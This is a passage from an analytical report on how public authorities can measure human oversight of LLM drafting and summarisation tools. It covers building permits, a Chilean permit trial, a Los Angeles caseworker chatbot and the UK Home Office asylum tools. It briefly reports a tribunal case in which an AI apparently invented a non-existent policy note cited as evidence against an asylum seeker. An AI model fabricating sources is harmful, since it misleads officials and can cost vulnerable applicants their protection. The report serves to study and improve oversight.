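The first two shares need not add up to 100%. If officers receive 50 wrong drafts, sign 10, correct 35 and replace the errors in the other five with new ones, *s* is 20% and *d* is 70%. An authority that looked only at *s* would think its officers had corrected 80% of the errors. If unaided officers make the same mistakes in 8% of their decisions on these files, automation bias accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points.

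The trial should report missed omissions separately, because a low overall miss rate can hide a high one for omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, describes a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find. Suppose 30 drafts each contain one wrong statement and ten others each have one omission. If officers miss three of the wrong statements and seven of the omissions, they have missed 25% of all errors but 70% of the omissions.

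### Measuring time

The clock should run from the moment the officer opens the file until the decision is ready, without breaks but with the time it takes to load documents into the tool. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of the time, because a care home can take fifteen times as long as a garage and would otherwise dominate the average. The result is a ratio:

*r* = exp(mean of ln *t*<sub>with</sub> − mean of ln *t*<sub>without</sub>).

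An *r* of 0.8 means that a typical file takes 20% less time with the tool.

This ratio can mislead a budget office. Suppose the tool cuts the time for a garage file from 20 minutes to 15, but raises the time for a care home file from 300 minutes to 330. Then *r* is about 0.91, a saving of 9%, although the two files together take 25 minutes longer. The authority should also look at total hours.

It also helps to time reading and writing separately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which AI drafts of replies to patients increased clinicians' reading time and left their reply time unchanged. A permit tool could have the same effect if officers read both the draft and the file and still rewrite half the reasons.

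### Good judgment or mere suspicion

An officer who catches more wrong drafts than a colleague may be better at telling good drafts from bad, or may just reject more drafts of every kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

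Let *h* be the share of wrong drafts that an officer rejects and *f* the share of correct drafts that the same officer rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

The first number, *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the officer tells wrong drafts from correct ones. It is the standard symbol and is different from *d*, the share of wrong drafts put right. The second, *c*, is the officer's general inclination. A positive *c* means a tendency to sign and a negative one a tendency to reject. Three invented officers show how this works:

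| Officer | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Officers B and C miss the same number of errors, but for different reasons. B can tell good drafts from bad as well as A can but is more willing to sign, so telling B how often the tool is wrong might be enough. C has trouble telling them apart. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists possible causes of this problem, including a badly designed screen, too little time, and deficits in attention, motivation or training.

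A may not be the best of the three. If 2% of drafts are wrong and every rejected correct draft leads to a wrong decision, 10.2% of A's decisions are wrong, compared with 2.7% of B's. But A signs only four wrong drafts per thousand files, while B signs ten. A's caution is worthwhile only if signing a wrong draft does at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true if the error concerns a missing escape route, but it is unlikely if it concerns a parking space.

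*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accuracy score alone can mislead. Five LLMs checked restaurant recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly verified them. With the most detailed accounts, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The LLMs still caught nearly every error, but they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. Their *d*′, which measures the ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, didn't fall, so the lower accuracy reflected a greater tendency to reject. No humans took part, so the study illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how officials would react.

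The formulas give no finite result when an officer catches every error, because *z*(100%) is infinite. Chen and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or about 95%. With only ten wrong drafts per officer, individual values of *d*′ are rough even with this correction, and the authority should rely only on group values.

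### The Chilean permit trial

Díaz and Weintraub (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Permit Review*, registered a trial that closely resembles the running example. Six architects each carry out the first technical review of the same 34 real applications for minor works, 14 from the Chilean municipality of Renca and 20 from Rancagua. Most are for small extensions or modifications that do not alter the structure. Each review produces a report of observations on the application, so the AI platform supports a step before the decision and does not draft the permit.

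The registration doesn't name the platform, but it is very probably Revi, which the Chilean Chamber of Construction, an industry association, developed with the country's national AI centre. Rodríguez Botto's *IA para revisión de permisos de edificación reduce hasta 30% los tiempos* (2026) names Renca as one of Revi's most advanced users and mentions a planned independent measurement by the University of Chile, where Díaz works. El Tipógrafo's *Rancagua lanza Revi, plataforma de IA para agilizar permisos de edificación* (2026) covers the launch in Rancagua.

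If the tool being tested is Revi, deployment came before the trial. *Revi, permisos con IA* (Ortega, 2026) reports that 17 municipalities were using the platform by August 2026 and that the Chamber planned to add another 53 in 2027. The Chamber's estimate that Revi shortens reviews by 25–30% comes from the municipalities that use it.

Díaz and Weintraub group the 34 applications into 17 pairs. For each pair, a computer picks which application counts as the first and draws one of the 20 possible groups of three architects. Those three review the first application with the platform and the second without it, while the other three do the reverse. Of the 204 reviews, each application gets three with AI and three without, and each architect does 17 of each kind, so a slow architect or a messy application affects both conditions equally. The computer also shuffles the order of the files for each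 architect.

The main outcome is the time per review, and the registration shows how small an effect the trial can detect. After allowing for differences between architects and between applications, a field pilot left a standard deviation of 0.61 in the logarithm of the time. For a single application, the difference between the average of three reviews with AI and the average of three without has a variance of 0.61² × (1/3 + 1/3). Averaging over 34 applications gives a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the result, of

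0.61 × √(2/(3 × 34)) ≈ 0.085.

(The registration writes the formula with an *N* and gives *N* as 204, the number of reviews, but 0.085 is the result for 34, the number of applications.)

Díaz and Weintraub want an 80% chance of detecting a real saving with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This requires a true effect of at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors, or 0.21 on the logarithmic scale. Since *e*<sup>−0.21</sup> is about 0.81, the smallest saving the trial can reliably detect is 19.1%, or about 13 minutes of the pilot's 69-minute average. If the true saving is 25%, the low end of the Chamber's estimate, the trial would detect it about 96% of the time. The pilot's standard deviation is uncertain, and at the upper end of its range (0.83) the smallest detectable saving rises to 25.1%.

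This design is good for testing whether the platform saves time on these applications. But thirteen minutes may not matter much to applicants, because a faster review helps them only if it shortens the queue. Rodríguez Botto cites an official study in which permits took 126 days on average, and most of that must be waiting.

The trial is a weaker test of human oversight because quality is a secondary outcome, although Díaz and Weintraub plan to measure it well. Markers who don't know which reports had AI support will compare each one with a reference report. They will count the relevant problems that the architect found and the observations that have no legal basis. These measures are closely related to omission errors and spoiled drafts.

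Readers could still recognise some of the AI's reports by their style. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, described in the review of patient messages, health professionals correctly identified 73% of the replies written by GPT-3.5 but only half of those written by doctors, so they were not very good at telling the two apart.

The registration mentions no inserted errors, so the trial can show whether reports get better or worse overall, but not directly how often architects follow the platform when it is wrong. Díaz and Weintraub could get some of this information by keeping the platform's suggestions and having the markers compare them with the reference reports. If the platform missed a serious problem in five applications, there would be 15 reviews in which an architect could have caught it. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison would take little extra work.

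The registered power calculation covers only time. A non-significant difference in quality won't prove that quality stayed the same, because the trial may have been too small to detect a loss. The orthopaedic study includes the same warning about its comparison of more and less senior physicians. To show that quality hasn't suffered, researchers have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the loss is below it.

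A trial with six architects also provides little evidence about officials in general. They work in a laboratory setting that imitates a municipal office, and at the pilot's average of 69 minutes per review, 34 reviews in 12 working days take a little over three hours a day. The standard error of 0.085 assumes that the platform helps all six equally. If the saving instead varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the standard error for a conclusion about architects in general would grow to √(0.085² + 0.2²/6), or about 0.12, and the smallest detectable saving would rise to about 25%. Recruiting more architects would reduce the error added by this variation, but having the same six review more applications would hardly help.

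Data collection was due to run from 7 to 23 October 2026, and the registered end date is 31 March 2027. No results had appeared by early December.

### How many officials to test

A study of automation bias needs more people than a study of time, because each wrong draft yields only a yes or a no. Suppose an authority expects its officers to sign about 20% of wrong drafts and wants to know the true share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If all judgments were independent, it would need

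*n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

They aren't independent if several come from the same officer, since careful officers catch most errors and careless ones miss most. The within-person correlation ρ describes how alike one officer's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (the officer catches either everything or nothing). With *m* wrong drafts per officer, the required number grows by the factor

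1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For ten wrong drafts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The authority then needs about 467 judgments, or 47 officers. Nobody knows ρ for permit officers before a study, so it is sensible to try several values:

| Wrong drafts per officer | Officers needed if ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 69 | 108 |
| 10 | 36 | 47 | 91 |
| 20 | 24 | 36 | 82 |

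Doubling the files per officer reduces the number of officers needed by less than half, and at a correlation of 0.3 it barely reduces it. These figures assume that the officers are a small sample from a large group, so an authority that tests 47 of its 60 officers can be more certain than the formula implies.

The choice of errors matters just as much and is easier to overlook. If all 47 officers get the same ten wrong drafts, the result depends heavily on those ten. Suppose the share of officers who miss an error varies between errors with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible if some errors are obvious and others subtle. The choice of errors alone then adds a margin of 1.96 × 25/√10, or about 15 points either way. If each officer instead sees a different ten from a pool of 40 errors, this margin falls to about 8 points. Writing 30 more errors is probably less work than finding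 more officers.

A small study is much less precise. If 20 officers each spend one day on eight files, two of which have wrong drafts, the authority gets 40 judgments on wrong drafts. If the officers sign 20% of those drafts, and the correlation between judgments by the same officer is 0.1, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 33%. Such a study can show whether officers sign most wrong drafts, but it can't distinguish a fairly good result from a poor one. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that tests with real people take a lot of resources and expertise, and suggest using them where a checklist gives no clear result.

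A within-officials design reduces the number of officers needed for the comparison with unaided work. Suppose unaided officers make a certain mistake in 10% of files and officers with a wrong draft make it in 20%. The authority wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and each officer can handle 20 of the relevant files. If the correlation between decisions by the same officer is 0.1, a between-officials design needs 58 officers. If each officer decides ten files with a wrong draft and ten without any draft, 18 are enough, because differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. The true number will be somewhat higher, since wrong drafts don't mislead everyone equally. Both designs also need plenty of files with correct drafts.

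Officers who catch every error in a trial may still miss some in practice. Suppose officers review 60 drafts that overlook a missing escape route and catch the error every time. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 independent judgments would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so the result is still compatible with a true rate just under 5%. If six officers made ten judgments each, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same officer, the 60 judgments would provide only as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate would rise to about 9%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take roughly 300 independent judgments without a miss. Few authorities can collect that many for every type of error, so they should use most of their wrong drafts to test the mistakes that could kill someone.

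## Piloting on live cases

In a pilot, planning officers use the tool on live applications, so their decisions affect real applicants, unlike in a controlled trial. Pilots often run for months, which is long enough for habits to form. An officer who opens every site plan in March may have stopped by June, and another may have stopped looking at the tool's drafts.

Caseworkers used a chatbot less over time in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, which Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. The pilot involved 61 caseworkers at six organisations, and the chatbot was built into software for finding benefits for clients. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, and they sent 14 prompts each on average, or one a week. Use was highest at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept promoting the tool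 and colleagues helped each other.

The randomised experiment from the same project could not have shown how often caseworkers would consult the chatbot, because it put a suggestion next to every question. Even a good chatbot can't change many answers if people consult it only once a week. The experiment produced the project's best-known result, an average improvement of 40% in caseworkers' accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes this figure to the experiment and the pilot together, but the pilot did not measure accuracy.

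Falling use is hard to interpret. The caseworkers may have noticed the chatbot's mistakes, learned the rules well enough not to need it, or forgotten it was there. The researchers had usage logs, surveys and interviews, but none of the outcomes they list is a count of the wrong answers caseworkers followed during the pilot.

A permit tool would produce a draft decision for every file, whether or not anyone wanted it. Officers who have stopped using the drafts are easy to spot because they write their own decisions, but it is harder to tell when officers have stopped reading the files.

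Suppose officers in a pilot receive 1,000 drafts and correct 20 of them. They caught four in five errors if 25 drafts were wrong, but only one in five if 100 were. The pilot's log would be the same in both cases, so the authority can't tell how well human oversight works unless someone finds out which drafts were wrong.

Asking staff for their views is no substitute for checking whether a tool's outputs are wrong and whether staff rely on the wrong ones. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an LLM tool that the department developed for its own use and tried out from December 2024 to March 2025. The department says the evaluation covers the benefits and challenges of using Redbox and staff attitudes to AI, but this description doesn't mention wrong outputs or reliance on them. The report came out on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended,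 when the government had already replaced the department with a new one. Other authorities can't learn much about a current tool from results that arrive so late.

### From unseen drafts to wider use

The safest way to start is a parallel run, in which the tool drafts a decision for each live file and the officer decides as usual without seeing the draft. Applicants face no risk from wrong drafts, but the tool does process their data, so the hosting and the legal basis have to be in place first.

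The parallel run tests the tool on kinds of files that may be missing from a set of closed cases, such as a site plan photographed with a phone or an application under a rule that changed last month. Experts then compare the tool's drafts with the officers' decisions. They need to review every file on which the tool and the officer disagree. They also need to review a random sample of the files on which the two agree, because both can make the same mistake.

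Suppose the authority does this for 400 files:

| Result of the comparison | Files | What the experts find |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and officer disagree | 40 | Draft wrong in 25, officer wrong in 10, both lawful in 5 |
| Draft and officer agree | 360 | Both wrong in 1 of the 60 files checked, so about 6 in all |

The estimated share of wrong drafts is (25 + 6) / 400, or about 8%. The officers' own error rate is (10 + 6) / 400, or 4%, which gives the authority a baseline for unaided work on live cases. Both figures are rough, because one shared mistake in 60 files is compatible with anything from almost none to about 30 in the full 360.

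The comparison should include the facts as well as the outcome. If a draft gives the setback as 3.4 metres and the officer's decision gives it as 2.4 metres, both need a second look, even if both refuse the permit for another reason. If the unseen draft mentions a missing escape route that the officer overlooked, the experts have to tell the officer before the permit goes out, but the officer's original decision still counts as an error in the results.

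A parallel run can't show how officers react to wrong drafts, because they don't see the tool's drafts. For that, a few officers have to start using the tool, with a second official checking their work before anything reaches an applicant. Checking decisions after the officer has signed them keeps applicants fairly safe and lets the authority see what the officer missed. Removing bad drafts before the officer sees them is just as safe for applicants, but officers then never face the errors they are supposed to catch.

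The second official should decide from the file alone and open the draft only afterwards. Otherwise, the same misread setback may mislead both officials. This roughly doubles the work, so the authority can do it for only a limited number of files. With 300 files and 8% wrong drafts, the officers would see 24 wrong drafts. If they corrected 15 of them, *d* would be about 63%, with a margin of error of at least 19 points either way. That is too imprecise to replace a study with inserted errors, but it is a useful check on one. If *d* was 70% in the study, 15 of 24 is consistent with that result. If officers corrected only six, conditions in the study were probably too easy.

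When the authority extends the tool to more teams, it learns more by choosing at random which teams start first. If three teams start in January and three in April, the second group's results from January to March show what would have happened without the tool. If all six start on the same day, the authority cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of a new manager or a spring with fewer cases.

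### The Home Office pilots of 2024

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has run one of the best-documented pilots of LLM tools in decisions about individual people. Its caseworkers interview asylum seekers and decide whether they qualify for protection. An interview transcript can be 50 pages or longer, and caseworkers must also research how safe the applicant's country is.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools, neither of which drafts the decision. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the interview transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries.

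| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, then September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
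| Interviews | 11 | 10 |

The 23 minutes are a 32% saving on the time spent reviewing the transcript, so caseworkers without the tool must have needed about 72 minutes. Of the 37 minutes for the policy search, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision.

To measure quality, reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group using the department's usual procedure. For each tool, they upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups. None of the faults they found in the summarisation pilot was reported to be linked to the tool.

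Of the survey respondents, 77% said that the summary helped them to understand the case quickly, but only 42% said that it contained the right amount of information. Some disliked that it didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. These references would have made checking easiest, but the designers had left them out to keep the pilot technically simple.

These pilots were better than many. They had comparison groups, involved real caseworkers and ran for weeks. The Home Office published their main weaknesses and recommended a full evaluation after deployment. But the published evaluation doesn't describe an unseen parallel run, and the results don't justify much confidence in human oversight.

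### What the pilots could not detect

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They found 9% to be inaccurate or lacking information and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers handled those cases in the normal way.

Removing the faulty summaries was responsible towards the applicants, but it took out most of the errors that could have shown whether caseworkers notice them. If the 334 logged cases were the 91% that remained, the specialists removed about 33 summaries. The Home Office could have kept these and shown them, with the transcripts, to other caseworkers in a test on closed files. This would have provided a small but realistic set of errors for estimating *d*.

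The check also meant that the pilot tested the LLM together with a specialist who read every summary. Caseworkers now use the tool without that specialist, so the finding that it did no visible harm to decisions applies to a safer system than the one they have.

Removing these cases may have inflated the time saving. An LLM probably fails more often on long, confusing transcripts, which also take people longer to read. Suppose the cases with failed summaries would have taken twice the average time. Removing them would then lower the average from 72 minutes to 65, even if the tool saved no time. About seven minutes of the 23-minute saving would come from removing those cases.

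The quality comparison was too small to rule out a serious loss. Suppose reviewers had assessed all 429 logged cases in the summarisation pilot, not just a sample, and had upheld 75% in each group. The margin of error for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 percentage points either way. Even if the 9% of bad summaries had stayed in and every one of them had ruined a sound decision, the loss would have been within that margin. The Home Office begins its evaluation with the careful statement that the tools "did not appear" to affect quality. By the conclusion, this has become a flat statement that the summarisation tool did not affect it.

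The published evaluation mentions no random assignment of caseworkers. The Home Office picked offices that were available and acknowledges that they may differ from others. Caseworkers logged their own cases, so the time savings depend partly on how accurately each group recorded its work. In the policy search pilot, caseworkers with the tool logged 5.4 cases each, compared with 7.1 for those without it. The evaluation doesn't explain the difference. The two groups may have had different duties or recorded their cases differently, but the minutes saved evidently didn't show up as more logged cases.

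The survey percentages are less reliable than they sound because few people answered. In the first summarisation phase, six of the 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Only six people (13%) responded in the second phase, and the Home Office rightly left out their answers. Two people out of 39 (5%) doubted the policy search tool's accuracy.

The Home Office examined over-reliance by interviewing users. None of those interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, or could, because a summary replaces no step in the process. But caseworkers could hardly know whether they had been influenced, as the experiment with product reviews suggests. A caseworker who did not know that a summary had left out a threat from the police would sincerely report that it had not influenced the decision.

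The claim also fits poorly with the time saving. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool can save time on the transcript only to the extent that the summary replaces it. This is slightly overstated, since a caseworker who read the transcript weeks ago may use the summary as a reminder and read faster the second time. The Home Office lists such reminders among the tool's purposes. It could have established whether summaries were replacing the transcript by recording which pages caseworkers opened and for how long.

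### From pilot to every asylum decision

All asylum caseworkers had access to the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summarisation tool from April 2026. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, has been the main critic of both. Its *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warned in January that summaries of interviews with people whose first language isn't English carry additional risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation.

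In March, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. The barristers point out that the Home Office seems to have judged the policy search tool's accuracy only by users' confidence, and they criticise the lack of detail on how it measured the 9% for the summaries. Both criticisms are fair. Confidence is a particularly poor measure here, because caseworkers in Los Angeles had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was.

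The Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that the barristers consider parts of this use likely to be unlawful, above all because applicants don't know about it. They also argue that the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate the tools before using them, including their accuracy, their effect on decisions, any discrimination, and whether something other than AI could save the same time. If a court agreed, English public law would come close to requiring a proper study. But the opinion was written for a campaign group, and no judge has endorsed it.

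Ministers relied on the pilots when MPs asked about accuracy. A week before the summarisation tool went live, the minister responsible gave a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), with the number of cases logged, the share of summaries removed (9%) and the share of users with doubts (23%). He added that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods. Their review gives some reassurance about the time savings, but not about errors that the methods were never designed to find.

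On 28 April, the day after the launch, Norris (2026) described the monitoring in a second answer, *Asylum*. Experts were still testing the policy search tool, caseworkers could report problems to a dedicated inbox, and regular quality checks covered interviews and decisions. The department was still setting out the same approach for the summarisation tool. Norris also stressed that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide.

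Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that nobody requires caseworkers to check the tools' output against the sources. Both statements can be true, because reading a transcript is a separate task from comparing it with the summary. A caseworker may read a 50-page transcript as required and still not notice that the summary puts an arrest in the wrong year.

The department's internal experts checked 203 summaries after the launch, according to Illingworth's account of its replies to freedom of information requests. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed. If the second verdict is the final one, 15% of the 203 were unfit for use. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that both figures are significantly higher than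 the pilot's 9%.

The pilot and post-launch figures come from different tests, so nobody can tell from them whether the tool has become worse. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. Since the launch, a summary has failed if experts find it unhelpful for getting an overview of the case or score it two or lower for consistency. Experts also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad relevance score alone can't fail it. The newer test is therefore stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions.

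Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, objects that the department checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases, or about 17,500 a month for four months. But the tool started on 27 April, so a more realistic estimate is about 54,000 cases over three months, which raises the share checked to 0.4%.

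The small percentage is the weaker part of the criticism. A random sample of 203 is enough to put the failure rate between about 10% and 20%, whether the total is 5,000 or 500,000. A bigger gap is that the published figures don't cover what happened after a summary failed. In a few days, experts could read the transcripts and decisions for the 30 failed summaries and find out how often the caseworker had noticed the problem. This would provide the first direct evidence on human oversight of the tool.

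According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports about summaries in four months. If 15% of the about 54,000 summaries were unfit, that is fewer than one report for every thousand unfit summaries. Caseworkers may have noticed many of the others and corrected for them, but an authority can't tell from an inbox whether they did.

Regular quality checks on decisions are more useful, since a reviewer who reads the transcript can find a missed fact whatever caused the mistake. But they depend on a quality assurance system that was working poorly. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the UK's Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that the core asylum offices had missed their quality targets for over two years. The target was for at least 75% of interviews and decisions to get one of the two best scores. Tuckett found limited quality assurance, few ways of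 learning from mistakes, and managers who put the number of decisions first. EIN quotes his verdict that quality had fallen to an "unacceptable level". He had sent the report to the Home Secretary on 5 March, more than seven weeks before the summarisation tool went live.

According to EIN, the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that even the expert testing of the policy search tool had ended. The Home Office has therefore published no measured error rate for the tool from either the pilot or general use.

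The Open Rights Group also doubts the promised efficiency. EIN reports the group's calculation that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures are poor evidence against the tools, because the Home Office reorganised its asylum work in late 2025 and many other things can change the number of decisions. But the department can't easily show that the tools improved efficiency either, because every office got the summarisation tool in the same month. If it had launched the tool first in a randomly chosen half of the offices, both sides would have a fair comparison.

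The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Illingworth reports that the department has refused an audit for now because the tools are still at an early stage. That reasoning is odd for a tool used on every asylum claim, and an early audit could still change the design. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the Chief Inspector's office, which is planning next year's inspections, has asked the group for more information. The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make all the decisions and has promised updated evaluations.

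Applicants could help find errors, but they don't see the summaries. They know better than anyone whether a summary of their own interview leaves out something important. In its pilot, a building authority could send each applicant the list of facts in the draft before an officer decides. Applicants would quickly report a missing document or an overstated roof height. They would have little reason to report a setback misread in their favour, so the authority would still depend on its own checks or on the neighbour to catch that error.

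### A policy document that nobody could find

The UK asylum refusal that epicenter.works cites against Austria's bill concerned a woman from Morocco who, by the group's account, had fled forced child marriage and severe violence. The Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, considered the case in July 2026. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the refusal letter cited a July 2021 country policy note as evidence that Morocco protects women in her situation well enough for her to return safely. The judge could find no such note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team couldn't confirm that it had ever existed.

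The judge thought that the letter looked AI-generated and that an AI had probably invented the reference, but did not treat this as proven. The judge warned that it would be an extremely serious failing if confirmed. The case can't be counted as an error by the summarisation tool or the policy search tool, because someone may have used a general chatbot or made the mistake without any AI.

The letter reached the tribunal before anyone established that the note was missing. A short program could have checked the reference against the department's list of policy notes before the letter went out. Appeals also reveal errors unevenly, so an authority that counts successful appeals during a pilot will learn something about wrongly refused permits but almost nothing about permits wrongly granted for unsafe houses.

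A pilot can also avoid uncertainty about the letter's origin if the system saves every draft with the file, along with the model version, the documents it used and the official's changes. If a neighbour challenges a permit two years later, the authority can establish whether the figure of 3.4 metres came from the LLM or the official. It can also search for other permits with the same mistake.

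## Deciding whether to deploy, and when to test again

By the end of a study, a building authority has often paid for the tool, trained its staff and told the mayor when the tool will go into use. Almost any result can then look good enough to go ahead. If officials miss 40% of the wrong drafts, for example, the project team can stress that they caught most of them. The authority should therefore write down before the study which results would lead it to use the tool, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project, such as the staff council or a superior authority. Without such a rule, it is unclear what to do about a figure like the 9% of faulty summaries in the Home Office pilot.

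### The error rate with the tool

The rule needs a figure that counts both the errors officials let through and those they add. The formula from the first section provides it:

error rate with the tool = *e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*u*.

As before, *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, and *u* is the share of correct drafts that officials turn into wrong decisions. *a*, which equals 1 − *d*, is the chance that a wrong draft leads to a wrong decision.

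Suppose 10% of the tool's drafts are wrong, and officials make wrong decisions on 40% of the files with wrong drafts and 2% of the files with correct ones. Their error rate with the tool is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 5.8%. If they get 8% of the same files wrong without the tool, they decide better with it, even though 40% of the wrong drafts still lead to wrong decisions. In an authority with 2,000 applications a year, wrong decisions would fall from 160 to 116.

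But officers will probably catch fewer errors in daily work than in a study. If they caught 30% of the wrong drafts instead of 60%, the error rate would be 8.8%, which is worse than working without the tool. The tool breaks even at a catch rate of 38%. A cautious authority could assume a halved catch rate in its deployment rule, and the tool in this example would then fail.

The estimated improvement is also subject to sampling error. Suppose *e* comes from 500 drafts, *a* from 240 judgments on wrong drafts, *u* from 400 judgments on correct ones, and the unaided baseline from 400 decisions. If all of these are independent, the improvement of 2.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, so the tool could be anywhere from 1 point worse than unaided work to 5.4 points better. About 70% of the variance comes from the baseline, so adding unaided decisions would narrow the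 margin more than adding drafts with inserted errors.

An authority that wants better decisions should require the whole confidence interval to show an improvement. One that mainly wants to save time may accept a small loss of accuracy, but it has to set the maximum in advance. A loss of half a percentage point would mean ten more wrong decisions a year, in return for saving perhaps 1,000 hours of work. In the example, the loss could be as large as 1 percentage point, so the authority would have to test more files before deploying.

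Green would reject that trade, because he wants evidence that an algorithm improves human decisions before an agency uses it. This standard is sensible when nobody can undo the errors, but it seems too strict for decisions about parking spaces, especially if officers spend the hours they save on difficult files.

### How accurate the drafts have to be

The authority can also work out how often a tool must be right to leave decisions no worse. Let *N* be people's accuracy without a suggestion, *C* their accuracy after a correct one and *W* their accuracy after a wrong one. If a share *p* of suggestions is correct, average accuracy with the tool is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*. This equals *N* when

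*p* = (*N* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Gosciak and colleagues do not calculate this break-even point, but it follows from their figures for caseworkers with and without chatbot suggestions:

| Question difficulty | Calculation | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7) | 81% |
| Medium | (53.9 − 22.2) / (79.1 − 22.2) | 56% |
| Hard | (22.4 − 13.2) / (67.7 − 13.2) | 17% |

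A chatbot that was right 60% of the time on every kind of question would help caseworkers with hard questions but hurt their performance on easy ones.

The calculation assumes that a tool's overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to a correct or wrong suggestion. This was roughly true of the caseworkers, whose rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Over months of use, people may come to trust a good tool more. If accuracy after a wrong suggestion on an easy question fell from 29.7% to 15%, the break-even point would rise from 81% to 85%.

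The gap between easy and hard questions is probably also somewhat exaggerated. Gosciak and colleagues sorted most questions by how well the caseworkers without a chatbot had answered them, then used the same answers as the unaided baseline. Some questions will have been classed as easy because a few people guessed well, so the true break-even point is likely below 81% for easy questions and above 17% for hard ones. The 81% is also a rough figure because it is based on only four questions.

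A building authority should put its own results into the formula. In the permit example, officers are right 92% of the time alone, 98% with a correct draft and 60% with a wrong one, so the drafts have to be right 84% of the time for the tool to break even. If officers were right 95% of the time alone, the break-even point would rise to 92%. The authority should compare the tool's accuracy on each type of file with the break-even point for that type, because a tool that is 90% accurate overall may be much less accurate on care homes.

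### What the average hides

Suppose the tool cuts wrong decisions from 160 to 116 a year, but permits for houses without a required second escape route rise from one a year to four. The tool then prevents 47 ordinary errors a year but adds three that could kill someone. It does more harm than good if one missing escape route is worse than about 16 ordinary errors, and most people would surely say that it is. Since few studies can measure such rare errors well, it is safer to require officers to check the escape routes on the floor plans themselves, whatever the draft contains.

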